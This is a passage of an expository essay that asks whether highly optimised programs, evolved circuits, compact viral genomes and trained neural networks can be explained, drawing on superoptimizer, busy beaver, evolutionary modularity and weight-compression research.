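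One of STOKE's tests was Montgomery multiplication, a routine that cryptographic software uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. STOKE's version has 11 instructions. It is 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than the output of the compiler gcc with full optimisation, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten code. gcc splits one large multiplication into four smaller ones and combines the results, while STOKE's version uses a single processor instruction. This makes the faster version easier to explain, except for one line that copies half of a storage location onto itself. The line looks pointless, but it is needed because it also clears the other half.

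In another test, the original code cycled a variable through three values using an obscure formula full of bit masks, which programmers had devised for processors that lack a suitable instruction. STOKE found a five-line program that uses the obvious method of checking the variable's current value and changing it to the next one. Optimisation again made the code easier to read, because the unnecessary operations in the original were confusing.

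STOKE may favour programs of this kind. Schkufza and colleagues explain that random search succeeds when it can find parts of a correct program one at a time, with each part bringing the output closer to the right answer. STOKE could not build from scratch a program that rounds a number up to the next power of two, because a program that always returns zero gets all but one bit right, which leaves the search no way to improve gradually. Programs whose parts contribute separately are also likely to be easier for people to follow. If so, STOKE finds a biased sample of good programs, and the best ones might be more tangled.

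AlphaDev, a DeepMind system, treats writing a program as a game in which each move adds an instruction. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used it to find short routines for sorting a few numbers. Its routine for three numbers has 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version, and its routine for five has 42 instead of 46. An exhaustive search then proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. The search covered roughly 10^32 programs and took more than three days, even with shortcuts. The same proof is not feasible for four numbers.

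The saved instruction comes from what the researchers call the swap move. Near the end of the routine, the human version calculates the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. AlphaDev's version calculates only the smaller of A and B, which is enough because an earlier step has already compared B with C and put the smaller one in B. Without that step, the result could be wrong. For example, if A, B and C were 5, 9 and 2, it would give 5 instead of 2.

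The swap move shows how optimisation can make code harder to check. The last few lines are correct only because of something that happened earlier, so a reader who looked only at those lines would think they contained a mistake. In ordinary software, programmers often accept a redundant check so that each part makes sense by itself, but optimising for fewer instructions does not reward keeping it.

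People could still read the machine code. Mankowitz and colleagues worked out what it did and rewrote it in C++, and the maintainers of a standard software library adopted the C++ version. For sorting five numbers, the researchers used a version with 43 instructions instead of 42 because it led to more efficient C++.

### Turning one discovery into a rule

Someone can confirm that a shortcut works without understanding why. One sign of understanding is being able to say when else it would work. Compiler developers try to turn each optimisation they discover into a general rule, because one that applies to only a single piece of code is of little use to them. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*. Their system, LPG, uses a language model to propose a more general rule and other software to check that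 the rule is correct and makes code faster.

An LLVM compiler maintainer had written about one of their examples, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold." The code takes a number V between 0 and 63 and negates it as a 64-bit number. It then shifts a copy of the negated number eight places to the right and combines the two versions, setting each bit of the result to 1 if either version has a 1 there. The result is zero if V is zero and 64 ones otherwise, so the compiler can replace the calculation with a test of whether V is zero.

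Any shift from 6 to 58 places would work as well as the shift of eight. Negating a number from 1 to 63 gives 58 ones followed by six other digits. The shifted copy of the ones covers those six digits, so combining it with the original gives all ones. LPG's rule gives these limits for numbers of any width, and an LLVM maintainer agreed that the rule was correct and general.

LPG generalised 90 of 102 optimisations. It succeeded with 74 of the 81 that involved only integers, compared with 35 for an earlier system that searched for rules by enumeration. This suggests that most such optimisations work for a reason that a person or model can state briefly. However, the sample is biased towards that conclusion because it consists of short code fragments that developers had already noticed and thought worth reporting.

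### The longest-running small programs

Busy beaver machines are optimal in a different sense. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that takes the most steps before halting, among all those of its size that start on a blank tape and eventually halt. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step, the machine uses its current state and the digit under the head to look up in a table which digit to write, which direction to move and which state to enter next. A machine with five states has a table of only ten entries.

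A four-state machine that halts takes at most 107 steps, and a five-state one at most 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that runs this long in 1989. In 2024, an online collaboration whose members mostly had no academic post proved that no other five-state machine that halts runs longer. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

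There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables. The proof reduces these to 181,385,789 machines by filling in each entry only when a machine reaches it, and by treating machines that differ only in the names of their states as the same. Those that halt are easy to handle, because a computer can run them to the end. For the rest, the collaboration wrote programs that try to prove that a machine never halts. Most of these programs look for a set of situations that includes the blank tape, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. Coq, a proof checker like Lean, verified the whole argument.

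This method proves something about a machine without explaining what it does. Most of the 181 million machines can be proved to run forever without anyone looking at them, and only 13 needed individual proofs. One of the 13 settles into a repeating pattern only after about 5.42 × 10^51 steps. Another keeps two counters synchronized, using a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence. The last to be proved, Skelet #17, stores a list of numbers and halts only if they form a certain pattern, which they never do. The machine takes only about 44 bits to specify, but proving that it never halts took a whole paper, *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024), and the Coq version of the proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

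The champion is far easier to explain. The pattern on its tape represents a number x, which starts at 0, and the machine repeatedly does one of three things:

- If x is a multiple of 3, it replaces x with (5x + 18)/3.
- If x leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, it replaces x with (5x + 22)/3.
- If x leaves a remainder of 2, it halts.

This gives 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114 and so on up to 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2. The machine takes so many steps because its head sweeps back and forth across a lengthening pattern to update x, which takes roughly 5x²/9 steps each time. With these rules, someone can predict what the machine will do over 47 million steps in 15 lines of arithmetic, but the rules are not obvious from the table. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *5-state busy beaver winner*, Marxen and Buntrock reported the machine in February 1990, and Michael Buro first demonstrated its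 rules that November.

Michel (2013), in *Problems in number theory from busy beaver competition*, counted the rules needed to describe successive record holders. The five-state champion of 1983, which ran for 134,467 steps, needs seven rules. Two champions from the mid-1980s need five each, and the final winner needs three. So the descriptions got shorter as the machines got closer to the optimum. Nearly all the machines with fewer than six states that Michel lists work in a similar way, repeatedly applying a rule that depends on a remainder. This shared method resembles the recurring idioms in Massalin's programs. But Michel's tables include only machines that somebody had managed to analyse, and many others had not yet been analysed.

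### Six states

The pattern does not hold for six-state machines. In Michel's tables, the behavior of a machine from 2010 that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps can be described with only four rules, while one from 2001 that runs for about 10^1,730 steps needs 20. A complete account of what the 2001 machine does on other starting tapes might need infinitely many rules.

Nobody can check such runs one step at a time. *Analysing Busy Beaver Machines (Or How to Find Ossified Ocelots)* (Harland, 2026) describes a method for proving that a tape with a certain arrangement of repeated blocks will always turn into another arrangement, however many times the blocks repeat. A computer can then cover an enormous number of steps at once. The current six-state record is even larger, exceeding a tower of exponents 2^2^2… whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos.

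Other six-state machines have simple rules, but nobody can work out whether they ever halt. The best-known is Antihydra, which in effect starts from the number 8. It multiplies an even number by 3/2, and it multiplies an odd number by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra halts if there have ever been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues treat odd and even as coin tosses and put the chance of this at about 1 in 10^224,394,395. Nobody can prove that it will never happen, and the resemblance to the Collatz conjecture suggests that a proof would be very hard. Finding the six-state busy beaver requires settling this question, so Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove its value.

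Antihydra has a table of 12 entries, which takes less than 60 bits to specify. People fully understand how it works and can say with near certainty what it will do, but they can't prove it. Making the program longer or more redundant would not give them a proof.

AI systems have begun to find explanations for these machines. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini models to study about a thousand six-state machines that nobody had settled. The system searches a machine's tape for repeating blocks, generates candidate rules for how they change without using the machine's table, and proves the rules with a proof checker. It proved exact rules for 11 machines that had no earlier published analysis, though whether those machines halt is still unknown. Only 50 of the six-state machines appeared to follow rules of this kind. The others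 may have explanations of a different form, or no short explanation.

Proofs are also getting easier to produce. Stérin (2026), in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, reported that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 lemmas behind the four-state value, with no human help beyond the prompt. In 70% of cases its proof was shorter than the original. In March 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Jason Yuen used the same model to prove that the last 140 undecided programs in a related problem never halt. A more capable prover may therefore succeed on a machine that has resisted analysis, but a proof that the machine never halts could still leave people with no clear idea of what it does.

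### From a dozen instructions to a billion weights

In these cases, the length of a program doesn't reliably indicate how much explanation it needs. The four-instruction program takes a paragraph to explain, and the 18-instruction program takes little more because its instructions repeat one idea. Among the five-state machines, the champion can be explained with three rules, while Skelet #17 has a proof of 7,000 lines. The amount of explanation seems to depend more on how often a program reuses an idea and how many of its parts make sense only in light of other parts.

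These two influences have opposite effects as programs grow. If large optimal programs are built mostly from a limited stock of idioms, each new part will be easier to explain to a reader who has learned them. If they are full of dependencies like AlphaDev's swap move, the effort needed to explain them could grow much faster than their length. A program of 12 instructions has 66 pairs of instructions that might depend on each other, while a network with a billion weights has about 5 × 10^17 pairs of weights. We can't tell from examples of 18 instructions or fewer which influence would be stronger at that scale.

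The small programs also had advantages that a large network lacks. Massalin knew exactly what the sign program was supposed to compute, which made it much easier to work out how each instruction helped. Someone studying part of a language model usually has to discover both what it does and how. The programs for signs, minimums and sorted lists also need no stored facts about the world, such as the usual colour of tyres, while a capable agent may consist mostly of such facts.

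No one knows what an optimal network of that size would look like, either. AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine is already near the limit of what exhaustive search can prove optimal. Training improves a network by small adjustments and, like STOKE, is not guaranteed to find the best result. A trained network may therefore be hard to read because it is cluttered, as the formula full of bit masks was, and a better optimiser might make it clearer.

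## Evolved circuits and genomes

Superoptimizers are restricted to instructions whose effects a processor's manual defines. Evolution makes random changes to designs and keeps the ones that perform better, so a design can depend on anything that helps, including undocumented physical effects. Engineers have evolved electronic circuits this way, and natural selection has shaped genomes, some under a strict size limit, for billions of years.

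### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with logic cells that software can rewire. The experiment used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass the result on. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, specified the whole corner.

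The circuit had to distinguish two tones, of about 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

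Evolution started from 50 random strings and repeated these steps:

1. Load each string onto the real chip, play ten half-second tones in random order, and score the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.
2. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation.
3. Produce the other 49 from parents chosen by score, often combining two parents, and flip about 2.7 bits in each.

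The best circuit of the first generation output 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many cells constant as he could without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 of the 100 cells had to stay active. A few of these had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant severely impaired the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The cells were also not working as logic gates. The chip's designers meant each cell to output a clean 0 or 1, but the circuit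 was full of feedback loops, and circuits from intermediate generations produced voltages in between.

The circuit worked across the 10 °C range of temperatures during the run, but made brief errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. These failures were partial, but they show that the 1,800 bits did not completely determine the circuit's behavior, so someone who had only the bits could not have fully explained it.

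### What later analysis explained

A later analysis explained much of the circuit. Treating the cells as ordinary logic gates gave a diagram with three parts. When the input goes high, the feedback loops in two of the parts stop working, and the whole circuit settles within about 20 nanoseconds into a fixed state, where it stays until the input goes low. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output correctly reflects how long the input was high.

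The researchers looked for hidden activity by measuring power consumption, probing internal signals and building a detector for very short pulses, and found none. They also simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version could tell the tones apart.

A clue came from an ancestor of the circuit, which oscillated after each pulse at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. In the final circuit, one part also starts to oscillate differently after long and short pulses, and the other two parts turn this difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie along the path of these signals and affect their timing. The investigators did not know how the chip stored the length of the pulse while nothing was happening, but they guessed that an electrical charge slowly built up or leaked away somewhere.

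They could still give a useful guarantee. The circuit returns to the same stable state every time the input goes high, so it is very unlikely to start misbehaving after a long period of normal operation. As with the perfect chess player, people could know something important about the circuit without fully explaining it.

This circuit was hard to understand because its cells could interact in any way that physics allowed, not because it was packed efficiently. Human designers divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts affect one another, because otherwise the calculations would be unmanageable. The circuit's score did not depend on how many cells it used, and 68 of them did nothing essential. Describing the 32 active cells takes 576 bits, and identifying them takes about 90 more. Even with an allowance for wires that pass through inactive cells, the total is well under half of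 the 1,800 bits. Thompson still thought the circuit used much less silicon than a human design would have, though he allowed that a genius might do better. So letting the cells interact freely probably made the circuit both smaller and harder to understand.

A program on an ordinary processor does not normally have this freedom, because manufacturers work hard to make every chip of a given model produce the same results despite changes in temperature and small electrical differences between chips.

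### Two genes in one stretch of DNA

øX174, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, has a genome of 5,386 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) that codes for 11 proteins. The genome has to fit inside a protein shell, which limits its length much as a fixed amount of memory limits the size of a program. If the genome is more than a few percent longer than normal, the virus reproduces less well.

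The genome fits partly because some of its genes overlap. A cell reads a gene three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Starting one letter later gives different triplets and so a different protein. In the sequence GATGCTA, for example, a cell reads GAT and GCT if it starts at the first letter, and ATG and CTA if it starts at the second. In øX174, gene E, whose protein bursts the bacterium open, lies entirely inside gene D, whose protein helps build the shell. *Origin, Evolution and Stability of Overlapping Genes in Viruses* (2021) notes that biologists first discovered overlapping genes in this virus.

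A stretch of DNA can encode two proteins because the genetic code is redundant. A triplet has 64 possible values, or six bits, but choosing among 20 amino acids takes only about 4.3 bits. Two unrelated proteins would need about 8.6 bits per triplet, so most pairs cannot share a stretch of DNA completely. Sharing works only if at least one protein can tolerate substitutions. It also makes the proteins harder to change, because a mutation that improves one may damage the other.

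Jaschke, Lieberman and colleagues (2012), in *A fully decompressed synthetic bacteriophage øX174 genome assembled and archived in yeast*, copied the sequences that genes shared so that every gene had its own complete stretch of DNA. They then made 22 single-letter changes so that the cell would not also start reading the old gene inside the new copy. For example, changing the first T in GATGCTA to C turns GAT into GAC, which specifies the same amino acid, but also turns ATG, the usual signal to start a protein, into ACG.

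Separating the genes added 909 nucleotides, and the full design, at 6,302 nucleotides, was too long to fit in the virus's shell. To make room, the researchers removed most of gene F, which codes for the shell's main protein, and put a working copy into the host bacteria. The virus could then reproduce, but only in those bacteria. When the bacteria made little of the missing protein, the virus cleared patches of bacteria only 0.6 mm wide. When they made plenty, the patches averaged 4.1 mm, close to the natural virus's 4.4 mm. Jaschke and colleagues concluded that the overlaps contained no essential information.

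More detailed measurements by Wright, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Genome Modularization Reveals Overlapped Gene Topology Is Necessary for Efficient Viral Reproduction*, did find that the virus with separated genes was worse at replicating and at attaching to bacteria, and that its particles were less stable. About 30% of its proteins appeared in abnormal amounts. The overlaps may have helped regulate the genes, but *A computational model for bacteriophage ϕX174 gene expression* (2024) points out that separating the genes could also have accidentally altered control sequences, or changed protein levels by reordering the genes.

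The compact genome saved space but was harder to take apart. The overlap was limited, though. Studies estimate that 17% to 26% of the genome codes for more than one protein, so most of the sequence still encodes one gene at a time. Researchers could also work out where each gene began and ended, and the version with the genes separated worked roughly as they expected.

Since 2025, researchers have also used generative AI models trained on DNA to design complete, working genomes of this kind that differ from any found in nature. A mixture of the new viruses overcame resistance in some strains of *E. coli*, but a comparable mixture of natural relatives could not. Researchers can therefore design a very compact genome without first separating its genes, though this does not mean anyone can explain why a particular sequence works.

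### Whether lack of space causes overlap

If limited space causes genes to overlap, viruses with larger genomes should have less overlap. *The evolution of genome compression and genomic novelty in RNA viruses* (Belshaw, Pybus and Rambaut, 2007) found this pattern across all known species of RNA virus. But *Gene overlapping and size constraints in the viral world* (Brandes and Linial, 2016) found that many viruses leave much of their shell empty, which suggests that limited space is not the only reason genes overlap. It also found that viruses almost never have more than 1,500 overlapping nucleotides, even though the longest viral genomes are around a thousand times the length of the shortest.

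If that ceiling holds for larger genomes, 1,500 nucleotides could be over a quarter of a genome like øX174's but only 0.15% of a genome with a million nucleotides. But viruses with long genomes may be under less pressure to save space, so this is weak evidence about large systems that are also short of memory.

### Rebuilding the virus T7

T7, another virus of *E. coli*, has a genome of 39,937 base pairs, the paired letters of double-stranded DNA. Few of its genes overlap much, but the signal for starting one gene often lies inside the gene before it. Computer models of T7 treated its genes as separate units and sometimes made wrong predictions. In one case, they predicted that a mutant would grow faster than the natural virus, but it grew more slowly.

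Chan, Kosuri and Endy (2005), in *Refactoring bacteriophage T7*, changed the virus to make it more like the models. Refactoring is a programmer's term for reorganising code without changing what it does. They divided the genome into 73 non-overlapping parts and rebuilt the first 32. This replaced 11,515 base pairs with 12,179, and 30 of the 32 parts could then be cut out individually.

The new virus survived more than 600 simultaneous changes. It took 22% longer than the natural virus to destroy half of a bacterial culture, and formed smaller patches on a plate at body temperature. Chan and colleagues did not claim to understand everything they had rearranged, and only 35 of the 60 proteins that T7 might make had a known function. Clean boundaries between parts make it easier to remove one and see what happens, but they don't explain what that part does.

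*Evolutionary Stability of a Refactored Phage Genome* (Springman, Molineux and colleagues, 2012) tested whether natural selection would undo the refactoring. The researchers grew the rebuilt virus for about 100 generations in a rich broth and about 1,000 in a poorer medium, always with plenty of bacteria to infect, so that the fastest-growing viruses took over. The engineers had inserted or modified 65 short sequences to separate the genome's parts. The virus kept 45 of them in the broth and 40 in the poorer medium. It regained most of the growth rate it had lost, but in both media it still grew more slowly than natural T7 that had evolved under the same conditions.

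About half of the lost sequences disappeared in large deletions of a kind that also occurs in the natural virus. Others were probably harmful themselves. In both media, for example, the virus lost the sequences that separated gene 1.8 from its neighbours and returned to the natural arrangement. The overlap between genes 2.8 and 3, which Chan and colleagues had failed to separate, later turned out to help control how much protein the virus makes.

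Making the genome more legible therefore reduced performance modestly, and most of the added structure survived strong selection for speed. Chan and colleagues compare natural genomes with software and electronics designed by evolutionary algorithms, which often perform as well as human designs but lack readable descriptions. Their experiment suggests that engineers can add some readability afterwards.

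### Goals that keep changing

Selection can also create order without an engineer. Organs, proteins and gene networks often have modules, which are groups of parts with many connections to each other and few to the rest. Early computer simulations of evolution usually produced tangled networks instead.

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, suggested that real environments, unlike these simulations, keep changing. They evolved circuits that were built from simple logic gates and took four inputs, X, Y, Z and W. One goal was to report whether X differs from Y *and* Z differs from W. The other goal replaced the *and* with *or*. Both goals require the same two comparisons and differ only in how the results are combined.

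When the goal stayed the same, the circuits became tangled. When it switched back and forth every 20 generations, they evolved a separate module for each comparison and quickly rewired the connection between the modules after each switch. Modularity gave these circuits an immediate advantage, because a tangled circuit would have needed many changes at once. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, if the goal stops changing, a modular network soon acquires connections that improve its performance but make it less modular.

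The evidence from living things is less clear. The same paper reported that bacteria from more variable habitats tend to have more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) questions whether habitat is the cause. The simulations were also an unusually favorable case, because their changing goals always combined the same subproblems. If each new goal had required different comparisons, the old modules would have been of little use.

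### A price on connections

A much simpler pressure, the need to limit connections, also produces modules. Each connection in a brain uses space and energy, and longer ones also cause delays. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether this pressure alone was enough when the goal never changed.

The researchers evolved small networks that took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to report whether both sides contained an object. One set of 50 runs selected networks only by the share of the 256 possible images they classified correctly. Another 50 runs also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of their connections. This cost affected selection only a quarter of the time, so that performance still mattered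 more.

The results after 25,000 generations were very different:

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers in the median run | 98% | 100% |
| Runs that put left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that solves each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt when "both sides" became "either side" | 65 | 3 |

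Q measures how many more connections lie inside modules than expected in a random network with the same number of connections. The figures for adaptation come from additional runs that continued until the networks were perfect.

The units that solve one side perfectly are the best evidence here about legibility, because someone could point to one and correctly say that it indicates an object on the left. However, Clune and colleagues did not ask anyone to explain the networks, and a high Q would not guarantee that a person could.

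The extra constraint improved performance because networks with lower connection costs had fewer connections to tune, and a mutation in one module was less likely to disrupt another. Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range, many with low modularity and high connection costs. Selection for performance alone does not favor other perfect networks over these. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, however, lower cost was associated with higher modularity.

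Modules appeared even when the task did not divide neatly, such as reporting whether at least four pixels anywhere were on, though these networks were less modular. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that a connection penalty also leads to hierarchy, with modules inside larger modules, and that networks without the penalty did not become hierarchical even on hierarchical tasks.

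The way mutations work can have a similar effect without any penalty on connections. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compared mutations that add a random number to a connection's strength with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. Multiplication changes a weak connection very little, so connections that get close to zero tend to stay there. With multiplication, the networks became sparse, and if the task had separate parts, they also became modular. Addition did not have this effect.

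Clune and colleagues accept that an optimal tangled design usually outperforms an optimal modular one. Their result is about which networks evolution can find, and none of these experiments shows that the best possible network is modular. Supporters of the noise argument could reply that modules help an agent improve but would disappear once it reached the limit of its hardware. The return of tangles when goals stop changing fits that reply. But a search as large as the one for the best chess program is impossible, so any agent actually built will be one that some limited process could find.

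### Why simple forms appear so often

Some order may exist before selection acts. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argue in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* that random mutations produce simple forms far more often than complicated ones.

Their reasoning uses the same theory as the noise argument. Someone typing at random on a 50-key typewriter has about a 1 in 10^16,990 chance of typing ten thousand ones, but about a 1 in 10^48 chance of typing the 28-character program that prints them. If a computer runs whatever is typed, outputs with short programs will therefore appear much more often than outputs that need long ones. A genome is in some ways like the typed program, because it contains instructions for growing a form and mutations change it at random.

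The theory gives an upper limit on the probability P(x) that a random genome produces the form x:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

K(x) is usually estimated with a compression program. The constants a and b depend on the system but not on x. If a is 1, making a form ten bits more complex lowers the limit by a factor of 1,024. Since this is only an upper limit, some simple forms can also be rare.

Symmetrical forms are simple because a description of one part can be reused for the others. They can also be rare. Of the 13,079,255 shapes that can be made by joining 16 equal squares edge to edge, only five have all the symmetries of a square. In a model where shapes assemble themselves from tiles, Johnston and colleagues found that evolution produced highly symmetrical shapes far more often than a random choice among the possible shapes would. They found a similar bias in clusters of proteins, the folding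 of RNA molecules and a model of how genes regulate one another. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) reports the bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer draws from a short list of genes, but says that clear evidence will be harder to get for the growth of real bodies.

*Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022) calls this a bias in "the arrival of variation". It affects which forms are available for selection, but strong selection can still favour a complicated one.

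The bias is also about forms, while the noise argument is about code. Suppose a genome has 1,000 bits and a simple form depends on only 100 of them. The other 900 can have any values, so 2^900 genomes produce that form. Only 2^100 genomes produce a complicated form that depends on 900 bits, so it appears rarely. A typical genome for the simple form is mostly arbitrary bits that do nothing. It looks like noise because it contains so much waste, whereas in the noise argument code looks like noise because it contains none. A reader who could identify the 100 bits that matter would have much less to explain.

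This source of simplicity depends on the genome having spare bits. If every bit were needed, no simple form could benefit from having hundreds of idle ones. The bias toward simplicity is therefore weakest in the situation that the noise argument describes.

### Which limits resemble a hardware budget

The shell of øX174 limits memory almost directly, and the virus's genome evolved to use the same material for two purposes, much as features share neurons in superposition. Penalizing connections has the opposite effect, because the easiest way to reduce them is to keep unrelated parts separate. The effect of limited hardware on an agent therefore depends on which resource runs out first.

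Both pressures apply to real machines. Wires take up space on a chip, and moving signals along them takes energy and time. Another research group found that penalising connections also produced modules when they optimised the architecture of computer chips. But a program does not need a new wire to use a number stored far away in memory, so software may be under much less pressure than a brain to keep its parts separate.

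A fixed budget does not itself impose changing goals, though a machine that had to keep adapting to related tasks would face something similar. Thompson's circuit had a fixed area but was not short of cells, so its tangled structure is better evidence of the effects of unrestricted interactions than of scarcity.

None of these experiments limits memory and penalizes connections in the same system. Researchers could do both with the eight-pixel task by limiting the total number of bits used to describe a network's connections, then gradually adding a penalty for each connection. If modules survived when the networks had barely enough bits to solve the task, that would be evidence against the claim that scarce memory makes code unreadable. If individual units began to process both sides of the image as the limit tightened, the result would resemble the overlapping genes of øX174.

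## How tightly trained neural networks are packed

The most direct way to check the noise argument is to measure how much the weights of trained neural networks can be compressed. If the argument is right, the weights should be almost incompressible, and those of better models should be less compressible than those of worse ones. Measurements so far show that the weights can be compressed a good deal, and there is little sign that better models are less compressible.

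### Three features on two neurons

A network can save space in its activity as well as in its weights. Suppose part of a network has to track whether a text mentions tyres, penguins or chess. With three neurons, each feature could have its own. With two, the network can instead give each feature a pair of activity levels:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres | 1 | 0 |
| Penguins | −0.5 | 0.87 |
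| Chess | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If a text mentions more than one of these, their levels add together. To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two levels by the corresponding number in that feature's pair, adds the results and treats any negative total as zero. For a text that mentions only tyres, the total is 1 for tyres and −0.5 for each of the others, which becomes zero, so the next layer gets the right answer for all three.

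This is called superposition, and its drawback is that features interfere with one another. If a text mentions both tyres and penguins, the levels are 0.5 and 0.87, and each feature reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If it mentions all three, the levels cancel to zero, and the network cannot distinguish the text from one that mentions none. When each feature independently appears in 1% of texts, two or more coincide in only about 0.03% of them, which may be acceptable if it saves a neuron. When each appears in half of all texts, two or more coincide half the time. Superposition therefore suits rare features, of which the world has many. Larger layers benefit much more, because the number of directions that barely interfere with one another grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

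Neuron 1 is hard to interpret by itself because it goes up for tyres and down for both penguins and chess. But anyone with the table can read all three features, just as anyone with the code table could read the horse race results. The features are hard to read in practice because training doesn't output the table.

### Bits stored per weight

Researchers measure how much a network can store by training it on data with no patterns. A typical test uses sequences of 64 tokens (words or fragments of words), chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so each sequence contains 704 bits, and no rule can shorten it. After training, the researchers calculate how many bits they would need to record the sequences using the network's predictions. The reduction from the original number of bits is the amount the network has stored.

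Measurements of how much trained networks store range from about 0.78 to 3.6 bits per weight, depending on the network and the task. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested small sets of weights that developers add to a finished model, and reports 2.00 bits per weight on a model with 1.5 billion weights. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small networks that memorised random labels stored about 0.78 bits per weight. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found about 3.6 bits per weight in language models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per weight for invented facts that a model had seen a thousand times. All of these figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might store more.

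Morris and colleagues normally tested models with 16 bits per weight. Doubling this to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits stored nothing the test could detect.

These figures also limit how far anyone could compress the weights. If a network has stored 3.6 bits of random data per weight, no method can shrink its weights below about 3.6 bits each without losing some of that data, because random data can't be compressed. A 16-bit network filled with random data is therefore at most about 4.4 times as large as it needs to be.

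Real language models have more to learn than they can store. One model with 8 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of that. The noise argument depends on this shortage of capacity. The shortage also means that, unlike AlphaZero, the model has no known short description based on how it was made, because that description would have to include the training text.

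In experiments by Morris and colleagues, models mostly memorised their training text while it fitted into their memory. Once there was too much text to fit, they began to learn patterns that also applied to text they had not seen. One theory is that a full network has to save space by using the same information for many examples, which makes what it stores more general. However, people can't necessarily recognise a general pattern.

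### Whether newer models hold more

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether newer models store more facts for their size, using 1,400 questions that a model can answer only if it has stored the fact, such as the year an obscure institution was founded. Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, larger ones answered more questions correctly, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

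Newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size. In a sample of 100 models, scores rose by an estimated 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. They would have risen by 1.29 points a month under the densing law, a published trend in which the capability that fits into a given number of weights doubles about every 3.5 months.

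Li accepts that this trend is real for skills such as reasoning and following instructions. A skill can be a compact procedure, so better training can fit it into fewer weights. But a fact such as a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits, however good the training is. The results suggest that older models stored their skills wastefully. They give no sign that newer models fill their weights more completely, but they don't rule it out, because developers may have used any extra room for skills or for facts that the test doesn't cover.

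### Shrinking the file

Trained weights can be compressed somewhat without losing any information. Computers store each weight in a form of scientific notation. For example, 0.0123 is about 1.57 × 2^−7. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (here −7) and seven for the fraction (here the .57).

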